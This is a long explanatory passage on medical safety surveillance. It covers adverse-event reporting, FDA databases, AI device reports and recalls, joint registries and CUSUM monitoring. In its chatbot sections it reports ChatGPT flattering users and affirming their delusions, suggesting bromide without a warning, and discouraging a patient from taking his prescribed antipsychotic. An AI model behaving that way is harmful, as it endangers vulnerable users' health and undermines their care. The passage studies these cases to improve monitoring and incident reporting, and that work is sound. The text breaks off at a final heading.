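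One investigator had helped link phenylpropanolamine, an ingredient in cold and diet remedies, to strokes. He told the FDA orally because he understood his contract to mean the company would sue if he wrote to the agency first. Two cardiologists in different states each contacted the maker of a diet-drug combination, fenfluramine-phentermine, about patients with damaged heart valves. Company employees reportedly told each of them the drugs were an unlikely cause. The cardiologists later published their cases together. The FDA had been receiving reports of the same harm for months, but these were filed among reports of many other kinds of reaction, and its staff found them hard to interpret.

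The figure of 11 in 18 does not apply to doctors in general. SONAR's members chose drugs they already knew about, and kept only those with very large sales, many injured patients and an FDA debate about withdrawal. Companies had billions of dollars at stake in these cases, whereas a doctor who reports a rash on a Yellow Card has little reason to expect a threat. The study still suggests that the pressure is greatest when a report matters most. Follow-up studies looked at 14 of the 20 reactions these clinicians had identified and confirmed 13.

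### Reports from device makers

Device reporting in the United States relies much less on clinicians. More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Manufacturers must normally report an event within 30 days of learning of it, or within five working days for certain high-risk events.

Alexander Everhart and colleagues checked how well manufacturers met these deadlines in about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time and 9.1% more than 180 days after learning of the event, while another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices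 were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

Reports that reach the FDA may contain very little information. For decades the agency let some companies send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. It announced the end of that programme in 2019 but kept allowing summary reports through exemptions it never made public, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026). Kenner describes a new *BMJ* study of these summaries. In 57% of them, the manufacturer described a harm but identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11%, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

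A company has a financial reason to describe its product's failures vaguely, but it also knows which model and batch the patient received, information that doctors often lack.

### The FDA's 2026 reporting system

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database to replace the separate ones it had kept for drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. According to its launch notice, the FDA received about 6 million reports a year across seven databases (FDA, 2026). The first release covered drugs, vaccines and cosmetics, and device reports followed by the end of May, according to Chen. The FDA now publishes reports in near real time, whereas it used to update its public drug database once a quarter.

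AEMS mainly speeds up pooling, the fourth of the five steps from a harm to a change in practice. Outside researchers no longer have to wait for quarterly releases, which delayed reports by about six weeks on average. The FDA's own staff probably gain less, since they did not have to wait for publication. A shared database also makes it easier to search for harms that involve two kinds of product, such as a drug and the pump that delivers it.

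AEMS does not help a doctor notice a reaction or work out what caused it. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that companies' reporting duties have not changed, so a report that a manufacturer sends six months late will still appear about six months late in AEMS. The database also lacks the number of people who used each product. Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS what the real time adverse event dashboard means for litigators* explains that before opening the database, users must accept a notice that it cannot show how often a reaction occurs or confirm its cause.

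Faster publication might lead to an earlier change in practice, the fifth step, if journalists or lawyers find a pattern and press the FDA or a company to act. They might also find meaningless patterns. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* (2026) notes that it is unclear how anyone will check the credibility of reports that appear in real time.

Six weeks makes little difference for a drug that has been on sale for twenty years. It would matter more for a product that changes every three months, but only if someone had sent in a report that named the version.

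## Reports of harm from clinical AI tools and chatbots

Authorised AI devices fall under the same US reporting rules as pacemakers and hip implants. For *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Boris Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's device database and found 943 reports for 823 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, an average of little more than one each.

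Most of these reports concern a few products. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounts for 319, and a smartphone blood-glucose meter for 275. The other 821 devices share 349 reports, so fewer than half of them can have had any. The study says that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Its breakdown by product type does not support a figure that high, since the four largest types account for 776 reports, or 82%.

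The number of reports about a device is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers of the two most reported products may be more diligent about reporting. A platform for remotely monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Many reports also lack basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. These gaps matter more for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another, and without a date nobody can tell which version was running.

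A completed field in a report can still be misleading. The database lists two deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter, but neither report attributed the death to the meter. In another case, a heart-scan analysis cleared a patient who later had severe chest pain. The company filed this as an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

### Harms that are not malfunctions

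Manufacturers filed 91% of the reports as malfunctions, which the FDA defines as failures of a device to perform as intended. This category is easier to apply to a broken pump than to a prediction. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The prediction may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance have the disease, the device's predictions are badly wrong, but no single patient's record shows this.

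A model that performs worse in one population is hard to report for the same reason. Suppose a skin cancer detector catches 90% of melanomas in its maker's tests but only 70% in people with darker skin. A doctor who sees one missed melanoma has no reason to suspect a fault, because the software is running as designed and its label already gives a miss rate of one in ten. Six misses among 20 darker-skinned patients with melanoma would be suspicious, since chance would produce that many only about 1% of the time at the advertised rate. But someone would have to compare the 20 records to notice, and each doctor may have seen only one of them.

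Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on changes to a model's training data and conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. This should help with changes the manufacturer knows about, but it would help less if a hospital's patients had gradually become older and nobody had told the manufacturer.

### Few recalls, and what they leave out

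A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than a report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and the middle half ranged from 263 to 1,092 days.

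| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The recall rate was three times as high for devices without a clinical study, but much of this gap disappears when the researchers adjust for other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without one. These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% credible intervals, which under the model have a 95% probability of containing the true value, run from 1.2% to 12.7% with a study and from 1.6% to 16.8% without one, so they overlap almost entirely. The clearest difference was by type of device, as manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. Some of the hardware recalls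 may have had nothing to do with AI.

A recall rate below 5% may understate the problems with AI devices, though it could also mean that the devices are fairly safe. Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's reports and safety notices from 18 European countries for earlier signs of trouble with the 43 recalled devices. They found none for 22 of them, although their search by name may have missed some. If manufacturers found about half of these problems without any public report, similar problems probably remain in devices that nobody has examined as closely. The study also could not account for how much each device was used, and a device that hardly any hospitals use is unlikely to be recalled.

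MedTech Dive reported that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty when it authorises generative AI devices and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would be risky if the monitoring consisted only of reports and recalls like these.

Many hospital AI tools are not regulated devices, so their failures are reported to the hospital's own safety system or not at all. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Duke Health is adding a flag to its safety reports for events that involve AI. MedStar Health also lets staff report AI problems, but Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors centre, calls this "a weak solution" because staff may attribute an AI problem to something else. Doctors also cannot report errors they do not notice, and Ratwani described simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an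 AI-drafted reply to a patient.

### Bromide poisoning after advice from ChatGPT

General chatbots fall outside device reporting, so doctors have learned about their harms mostly from published cases, as they did with thalidomide. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He did not mention taking any medicines or supplements. His blood test showed a falsely high chloride level, which bromide can cause. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

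When he improved, he explained that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

The usual tests for a drug reaction work well for the bromide. The man took it before he fell ill, a blood test confirmed it, and he recovered over three weeks without it. These tests are of little use for judging ChatGPT's role. His doctors had no record of the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning.

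This makes the man's account plausible, but it cannot show what he read. His doctors think ChatGPT's answer probably suggested bromide as a substitute for other purposes, such as cleaning. If so, the answer failed by not including a warning, but he applied it to food himself, so it goes too far to say that he followed ChatGPT's instructions. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*).

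### Delusions during heavy chatbot use

Psychosis is more common than bromide poisoning and has many possible causes, so a chatbot's part in it is harder to establish, even with a transcript.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took several drugs at a recreational event and then believed that his brain had been perfected. ChatGPT told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment".

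| Test | Pierre and colleagues | Shah and Morrin |
|---|---|---|
| Did chatbot use come first? | Yes, but she raised the idea about her brother | The conversation began after he took the drugs |
| Did stopping help? | She recovered in a week, on antipsychotics and off her stimulant | He recovered over weeks, with treatment, sleep and no ChatGPT |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | Yes, within months | Not tried |
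| Could something else explain it? | Lack of sleep, a prescribed stimulant | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol, lack of sleep |
| Did anyone keep the conversation? | Yes | Yes, though other chats may exist |
| Which model was it? | GPT-4o, later GPT-5 | GPT-4o |

If the suspected cause were a drug, the return of the woman's delusions would be strong evidence against it. But by then she had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she was short of sleep again. She had also been switched to a different ChatGPT model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

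Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause of the man's psychosis than the chatbot. Their transcript is better evidence that the chatbot contributed to a narrower harm, his refusal of an antipsychotic. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking olanzapine, which his doctors had prescribed, and he refused it in the emergency department, partly because of the chatbot's advice. Investigators can check each of these steps, but nobody can tell how much a week of the chatbot's flattery added to the effects of a large dose of psilocybin.

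Other cases have similar gaps. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, but she also had a fever and a week of total insomnia. The 19-year-old man in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) was already being treated for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot could have hindered his recovery but is unlikely to have started his illness.

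*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) collected 35 instances in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of AI use. More cases like these would not help much to show that AI use caused the symptoms, because the timing could have other explanations. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have worked the technology of the day into their delusions for over a century. The onset of mania may also lead someone to talk to a chatbot all night.

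### Cases in patients' records

Two research groups have searched medical records for more cases. The Danish group screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. PsyPost reports that the group, which also searched for misspellings such as "ChatGBT", found 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots. The researchers judged that 38 of them had suffered potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worse delusions, in 11 cases.

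The 126 are only 0.2% of the patients. In a UK survey that Shah and Morrin cite, over a third of adults had used a chatbot for mental health support. The two populations differ, but the Danish notes almost certainly omit most chatbot use, and probably much of the harm too.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI harmlessly. The researchers suggest that people may be most vulnerable early in the illness, but doctors may also ask new patients more questions.

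The 0.013% figure is not the risk of using a chatbot, because the denominator includes patients who had never used one. Bergson and colleagues say that it converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This seems to be a coincidence, because OpenAI's figure comes from automated analysis of conversations and includes people who would have been ill anyway.

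The records contain even less information about chatbot versions. ChatGPT appears by name in the notes for 15 of the 28 cases, and the researchers linked cases to a model only by date. Twenty-four cases (86%) came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a span covering about 57% of the study period. GPT-4o's documented tendency to flatter users might explain the increase, but so might wider use of chatbots and greater awareness of the problem among doctors. Bergson and colleagues accept that their design cannot show cause, and call for studies that include chat logs.

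### What an AI incident report should contain

A drug report can be useful with little more than a drug, a dose, a date and a reaction. A report about AI also has to record what the tool produced, because the same product can give two people different advice. The table applies this to the invented case of the man who took ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice while on warfarin.

| Item | In the warfarin case | Who has it |
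|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, with date and time | The maker |
| Instructions | The maker's standing instructions, the man's own settings and anything the chatbot remembered about him | Mostly the maker |
| Input | All his messages, including the early one about warfarin | The man and the maker |
| Output | All the replies, including the one that suggested ibuprofen | The man and the maker |
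| What the user did | How much ibuprofen he took, and for how long | The man |
| Outcome | A bleeding stomach a week later, and how doctors confirmed it | The hospital |

No single person has all six. The simplest remedy would be a report button in the chatbot that automatically attaches the version, instructions and conversation, and lets the user add what happened next. A doctor could then ask the patient to press it. Patients who no longer trust the chatbot, or are too ill to use it, would need another way to report.

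The whole conversation matters, not just the last reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that mental health risk often builds over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. If a chatbot suggests ibuprofen for a sore back to someone who mentioned taking warfarin forty messages earlier, a screenshot of that answer would look like ordinary advice. *The Parallel Consultation* says that psychiatric patients may admit to using a chatbot but not disclose what they told it.

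### Replaying a saved conversation

A complete report would let investigators give the same conversation to the same model hundreds of times without putting a patient at risk. No drug report allows this, because a doctor who suspects that a drug caused harm can at most try it once more in the same patient, and often should not.

Suppose investigators replay the warfarin conversation up to the question about the sore back and collect 200 fresh answers. If 30 of them recommend ibuprofen, the failure rate is about 15%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 21%. The investigators can then change one thing at a time, such as moving the mention of warfarin into the final question. If none of 200 new answers recommends ibuprofen, the new rate is below about 1.5% by the rule of three. They would then know that the harmful advice depends on where warfarin is mentioned, and they could run the same test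 on the next version to see whether the maker has fixed the problem.

A small number of replays can be misleading because results vary by chance. At a failure rate of 15%, a single replay would look safe 85% of the time, and ten replays would all look safe about 20% of the time.

The version of the chatbot involved may also no longer be available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, four months before Shah and Morrin published their case, so a reader could not repeat the man's conversation there. A newer model may give a better answer, but this would not show what the old one did. Investigators would need makers to keep retired versions, and their standing instructions, available for testing.

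Privacy is harder to solve because a conversation about health may include a person's diagnoses, relatives and employer, and someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to consent to sharing it. Investigators can remove names and places, but they would then be testing a slightly different conversation.

Replaying a saved conversation is also less useful for harms that develop slowly, over many messages. If the model answers the fifth message differently, the user's saved sixth message may no longer make sense. Investigators can keep the history fixed and test one reply at a time, but they cannot find out what the user would have said next. Even if the model gives the same advice in every replay, that does not show that the user acted on the advice or that it caused the illness.

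### Ways to collect reports

Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news. The public AI Incident Database has an entry on the bromide case, which includes an abridged copy of the doctors' article and so has the same gaps. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that scans the world's news. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) lists the Danish study itself as an incident, so 38 patients are counted as one entry. The entry's AI-generated text says that chatbot use "directly led to" harm, which is more than the researchers concluded. Such databases can alert people to a new kind of harm, but the number of entries does not show how often it happens.

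Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose something closer to a drug reporting scheme. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience with it. The organisation running the scheme would decide in advance which patterns call for action, and would combine the reports over time to look for them. The paper contrasts the US scheme for vaccine side effects, which looks for unusual patterns, with a US database of complaints about banks, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. Researchers have found worrying trends in the bank complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that resulted.

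What a reporting scheme can achieve depends largely on who runs it. A chatbot's maker has the logs and can change the model at once, but it can keep the findings to itself. An outside body could publish the findings, but it would have little information beyond the reports and often no secure funding. A hospital is somewhere in between. Dai and colleagues describe one that collects clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, a tool that drafts notes from consultations. The hospital can group the comments to look for recurring errors, then warn its staff and press the supplier for a correction.

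Without such a scheme, the problems that get attention may be the ones that spread widely online. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within about a week of users complaining publicly that it flattered them. A failure that affects only people taking warfarin is unlikely to spread that way.

Additional reports may be mostly noise. If 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users complained each week, they would send 30,000 reports a week, and in two weeks as many as Britain's Yellow Card scheme receives in a year. Many would be about answers that were merely annoying, and some would be deliberately false. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that overly broad criteria "risk drowning signal in noise" and that several overlapping schemes could tire people of reporting. Review is also expensive, with estimates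 for a US scheme for cyber incidents running to billions of dollars over ten years.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that reporting start with a short list of serious harms and widen later, and that it be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. This seems sensible for chatbots, where a scheme could begin with cases that led to hospital treatment and have a transcript. Software could rerun many of these conversations and send the failures that recur to a person first. However, a narrow list would miss harms nobody has thought of, and an automatic filter could discard rare ones.

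The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest. Even then, the Act will add little information about injuries from these devices, because for these devices it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights and leaves deaths and injuries to the existing device rules.

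Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, but since August 2025 the makers of the most powerful models behind them have had to track serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, and report them to the EU's AI Office. Makers can report only the incidents they know about. The man with bromide poisoning told his doctors about using ChatGPT only after his psychosis had begun to improve, and they never saw the conversation.

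## Registries and continuous monitoring

A reporting scheme picks up a harm only if someone suspects the treatment. A registry avoids this problem because hospitals enter every operation of a given kind, whether or not it went well, along with the patient, the date and the exact product. Joint registries also record every revision, a second operation to replace part of the artificial joint. The full list of operations gives the denominator for the failure rate, and linking each revision to the first operation shows which brand failed. The UK's National Joint Registry has collected data since April 2003 and holds records of more than 4.5 million procedures, according to HQIP's *National Joint Registry Annual Report 2025* (2025).

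A registry can still miss harms. For example, a patient whose new hip hurts but who never has a second operation looks like a success in the revision figures.

### Metal-on-metal hips

The ASR, made by Johnson & Johnson's DePuy division, was a hip implant in which a metal ball moved against a metal socket. The resurfacing version capped the top of the thigh bone, and the conventional version replaced it. The ASR received European approval in January 2003, according to Medsafe's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants Timeline* (2012). Australian surgeons started using it the same year, when Australia did not require clinical evidence specific to a new hip implant.

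The dates below come mainly from *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011). The UK dates come from *Recall of medical devices* (2010), a notice from Singapore's regulator, the HSA.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Australian surgeons begin to use the resurfacing version |
| 2006 | Australia's joint registry publishes its first concerns |
| 2007 | The registry lists the resurfacing version as an outlier |
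| 2008 | The registry lists both versions as outliers |
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both in Australia |
| May 2010 | The UK registry alerts the UK regulator |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both worldwide |

In 2007, the ASR resurfacing implant would count as an outlier only if its revision rate was more than twice that of all other resurfacing implants combined and the difference was too large to be due to chance. Australian surgeons had replaced 10.9% of ASR resurfacing hips within five years, compared with 4% of other resurfacing hips, according to *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*. In the UK, the five-year revision rates were 12% for the ASR resurfacing implant and 13% for the conventional ASR implant, compared with 2.9% for all hip replacements. The UK comparison probably overstates the resurfacing implant's problem, because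 surgeons tend to use resurfacing in younger patients, who wear out any hip implant faster.

The registry took about three years to detect the problem, and DePuy took another three to withdraw the implant in Australia. Graves points out that the registry's early findings had already reduced the implant's use there. But according to the Parliament of Australia, about 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR by the time of the global recall, which followed new data from the UK registry that had not yet been published.

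Singapore's experience shows how little a small country can learn from its own reports. Surgeons there had implanted 319 of the hip implants since 2006, and HSA knew of one revision, which investigators judged unrelated to the implant. At UK rates, about 40 of the 319 would need revision within five years.

Large numbers also helped show which patients were most at risk. *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements* (Smith, Dieppe and colleagues, 2012) analysed 402,051 operations in the UK registry, including 31,171 with conventional metal-on-metal implants of any brand. Those with larger heads failed sooner, and women fared worse than men. In younger women, the five-year revision rate was 6.1% for a 46 mm metal-on-metal implant and 1.6% for a 28 mm metal ball in a plastic socket. A surgeon can use these findings to choose an implant, even though Graves could not yet explain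 why the ASR wore out so quickly.

Art Sedrakyan of Weill Cornell Medical College, commenting on that study, warned that registries cannot replace good studies done before a product goes on sale (University of Bristol, *Latest data confirms high failure rates for metal-on-metal hip replacements*, 2012). Evidence against the ASR had taken four to five years to accumulate, and more than 500,000 Americans already had metal-on-metal hips.

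### Testing data as they arrive

Analysts at a registry that publishes once a year could test its data every quarter or every week, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% significance level, a single test of a safe product has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If analysts test the data ten times as they accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%, and after 20 tests it is about 25%. If they keep testing indefinitely, a false alarm is eventually certain.

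A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated looks. It keeps a running total that rises when there are more failures than expected and falls when there are fewer. Begun, Kulinskaya and MacGregor (2019), in *Risk-adjusted CUSUM control charts for shared frailty survival models*, give a simple form of the score for each period:

score = O × ln(HR) − (HR − 1) × E

O is the number of revisions observed and E the number expected. HR is the increase the registry wants to detect, so it is 2 for a doubling. Each quarter, the registry adds the score to the running total and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. Without the reset, years of good results could hide a new problem.

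Suppose a registry expects 2.08 revisions of an implant each quarter and wants to detect a doubling. Each quarter's score is 0.693 × O − 2.08, where O is the number of revisions that quarter. Dividing the score by 0.693 gives O − 3, so the registry adds the quarter's revisions to a running total and subtracts 3. In this example, it raises an alarm when the total reaches 5.

| Quarter | Revisions | Change (O − 3) | Running total |
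|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | +2 | 5 (alarm) |

The chart raises the alarm because there were 17 revisions over four quarters, when about eight would be expected. No single quarter is remarkable, since five or more revisions would occur by chance in about 6% of quarters. If revisions occur independently at the expected rate, this chart gives a false alarm once every 35 years on average. If the rate doubles, the chart takes just under five quarters on average to raise the alarm. A lower threshold would detect the problem sooner but give more false alarms.

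If each chart gave a false alarm once every 35 years, a registry that ran 236 such charts would have almost seven false alarms a year. Begun, MacGregor and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates*, when they tested 236 types of hip socket on past UK data. They adjusted for the number of comparisons and for differences between patients, and aimed for a false alarm about once in 40 years. In their main analysis, twelve types triggered an alarm, but only three, including the ASR, did so persistently for a year or more. Three of the one-off alarms came from sockets with fewer than 60 patients.

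The method's first alarm for the ASR would have come in the last quarter of 2009, only months before the UK registry flagged the implant in April 2010. The 2019 study reports a bigger gain for another metal socket, the Biomet M2A-38, with alarms in 2010 or 2011, whereas the registry flagged it in 2014. But surgeons stopped implanting that socket in June 2011, so an earlier alarm might have prompted check-ups but would have spared few patients the implant. The 2020 method did not flag the Biomet socket until 2012, and a version that adjusted for differences between hospitals never did.

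Vaccine safety researchers use similar methods. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which combines vaccination and medical records from several healthcare organisations, has used a sequential probability ratio test to check new vaccines as often as every week. The test measures how much better the accumulated data fit a raised risk than a normal one, using a threshold set in advance to allow for the repeated checks.

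### AI tools and late outcomes

An AI tool's logs can show the number of uses, the version and the output almost immediately. Few drugs or implants have such a complete count of uses. But the logs do not show what happened to the patient, and AI device reports often lack even a date. If a tool misses a cancer, another hospital may find it two years later, and that hospital's records may not mention the tool.

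Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, accept in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring generative AI. They would like monitoring to cover people's long-term health outcomes, but expect separate stores of data to make this difficult.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose formal tests for tools that make predictions, such as a risk score or a diagnosis. They cite a review that found a plan for monitoring after release for only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA. The first test checks whether the data have changed since release, for example because patients are older, a disease is more common, or a new treatment has changed what a given test result means.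 If they have, a second test checks whether the tool's performance has fallen by more than a preset margin. A third step tries to identify the patients most affected, because performance can decline sharply in one group while the average stays good.

A hospital can test for a change in its patients or scans immediately, because it doesn't need to know the correct diagnoses. But such a change may be harmless, and with enough data even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. Testing the tool's performance directly is more useful but much slower. Suppose a tool detected 90% of collapsed lungs before release and now detects only 80%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, a hospital needs about 70 confirmed cases, which would take 16 months at one case a week, and the maker could well have updated the tool by then.

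Dolin and colleagues suggest ways to check a tool against fewer correct answers. A hospital can use an early outcome in place of a late one, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. It can also have experts check the cases where the tool is least certain, since errors are more likely there. However, the early outcome may stop tracking the late one, and the expert checks can miss errors the tool makes with high certainty.

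Clinical AI tools are also hard to monitor because clinicians act on their predictions. Suppose a tool warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the 60 cases. Only 30 patients deteriorate, so the tool appears to have given 70 false warnings when it actually gave 40. The tool looks less accurate as doctors prevent more cases. If the maker then retrains it on these records, the new version may predict a low risk for such patients. Hip registries hardly have this problem, because an implant gives no prediction that a surgeon could act on to prevent a revision.

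### Monitoring in radiology departments

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) is guidance for UK hospitals on what to do once a tool is in use. Hospitals should list their tools, decide what to monitor, collect the data, and act on problems. Monitoring covers a tool's accuracy, whether staff use it as intended, and whether it processes all the right scans promptly. Hospitals should compare the tool's output with laboratory results or the patient's eventual outcome where they can, and otherwise with the radiologist's report.

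Since October 2024, UK regulations have required the list to include the current version of any software that helps to interpret scans made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. The college recommends listing the version for other AI devices too. The software version is similar to the product identifier in a hip registry, but the list needs only the year the hospital installed it, which is too imprecise for a tool that changes several times a year.

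The guidance describes two problems that monitoring found at clinical sites. In one, at a breast screening site, the AI tool's recall rate, the share of women it flagged for further tests, tripled to nearly 50%. A routine update to the mammography system had altered the images, though the AI had not changed. Recalibration returned the recall rate to an acceptable level. Staff could see the problem quickly because they did not need to know which women had cancer. In 50 scans, the tool would have flagged about 25 women instead of the usual eight.

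The other site had updated a tool that measures lung nodules. Its auditors compared the old and new versions on the same scans and found different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. These figures are alarming, but someone would have to establish the right answer for each scan to know whether the new version was worse or had corrected the old one's mistakes.

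The guidance also suggests when a hospital might investigate. In its hypothetical example, the share of cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree rises from 3% to 8%. If each audit covered 100 cases, disagreements would rise from three to eight, which could easily be chance. With 500 cases per audit, they would rise from 15 to 40, and chance would be a poor explanation. The guidance lets hospitals set their own sample sizes and thresholds. Dolin and colleagues argue mainly that such rules for when to investigate should come with a stated rate of false alarms.

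Disagreement between radiologists and the AI can also fall because radiologists who see the AI's answer before writing their report come to agree with its mistakes. The guidance suggests starting in "shadow mode", in which the tool runs but clinicians cannot see its results. This also prevents clinicians' responses from distorting the outcomes. A hospital could run each new version in shadow mode as well, though clinicians would still be acting on the old version's predictions.

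Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, argue that doctors should be at the centre of monitoring because they can detect subtle errors that automated checks miss. They offer no data for this claim. It is probably true of errors that look odd to a specialist, but less so of errors in fluent text, which most physicians missed in the simulations Ratwani described. Doctors' feedback seems more useful for explaining a problem once it has been flagged than for detecting it.

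### Monitoring what language models have in common

Neither the radiologists' guidance nor Dolin and colleagues' tests cover large language models. A model that predicts sepsis does one job, so a hospital can check its predictions against which patients developed sepsis. A language model may summarise notes, translate instructions and answer questions in the same hospital, and each job would need its own measure of success.

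Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring by capability. In their example, a hospital pools complaints about three summarising tasks. They argue that the usual reason for monitoring does not apply to language models. A sepsis model gets worse as patients become less like those in its training data, but nobody trained the language model on a particular hospital's patients. Its performance varies for other reasons, such as the wording of its instructions or outdated medical knowledge.

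The main statistical advantage of grouping tasks is larger numbers. Suppose staff usually flag one omission a month in each of three summarising tasks, and one month they flag two, two and three. Even the task with three is unremarkable, because three or more would occur by chance in 8% of months. But the combined total is seven against an expected three, and a total that high would occur by chance in only about 3% of months.

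Grouping can also hide a fault that affects a single task. If staff flag four omissions in discharge instructions and one in each of the other tasks, chance would produce the total of six in about 8% of months, but four in one task alone in about 2%. A hospital therefore needs to monitor both the group and the individual tasks, although this requires more comparisons. Kellogg and colleagues would still monitor very high-risk uses separately.

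No hospital could have people read every output, so Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second language model screen them all and pass doubtful cases to a person. The second model would need checking too, since it may miss the same errors as the first. The system would also miss some use, because clinicians may write their own instructions for a model without telling anyone. The paper has no results from a real hospital, so it is unclear how many failures this approach would catch.

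### Who holds the data, and who should pay

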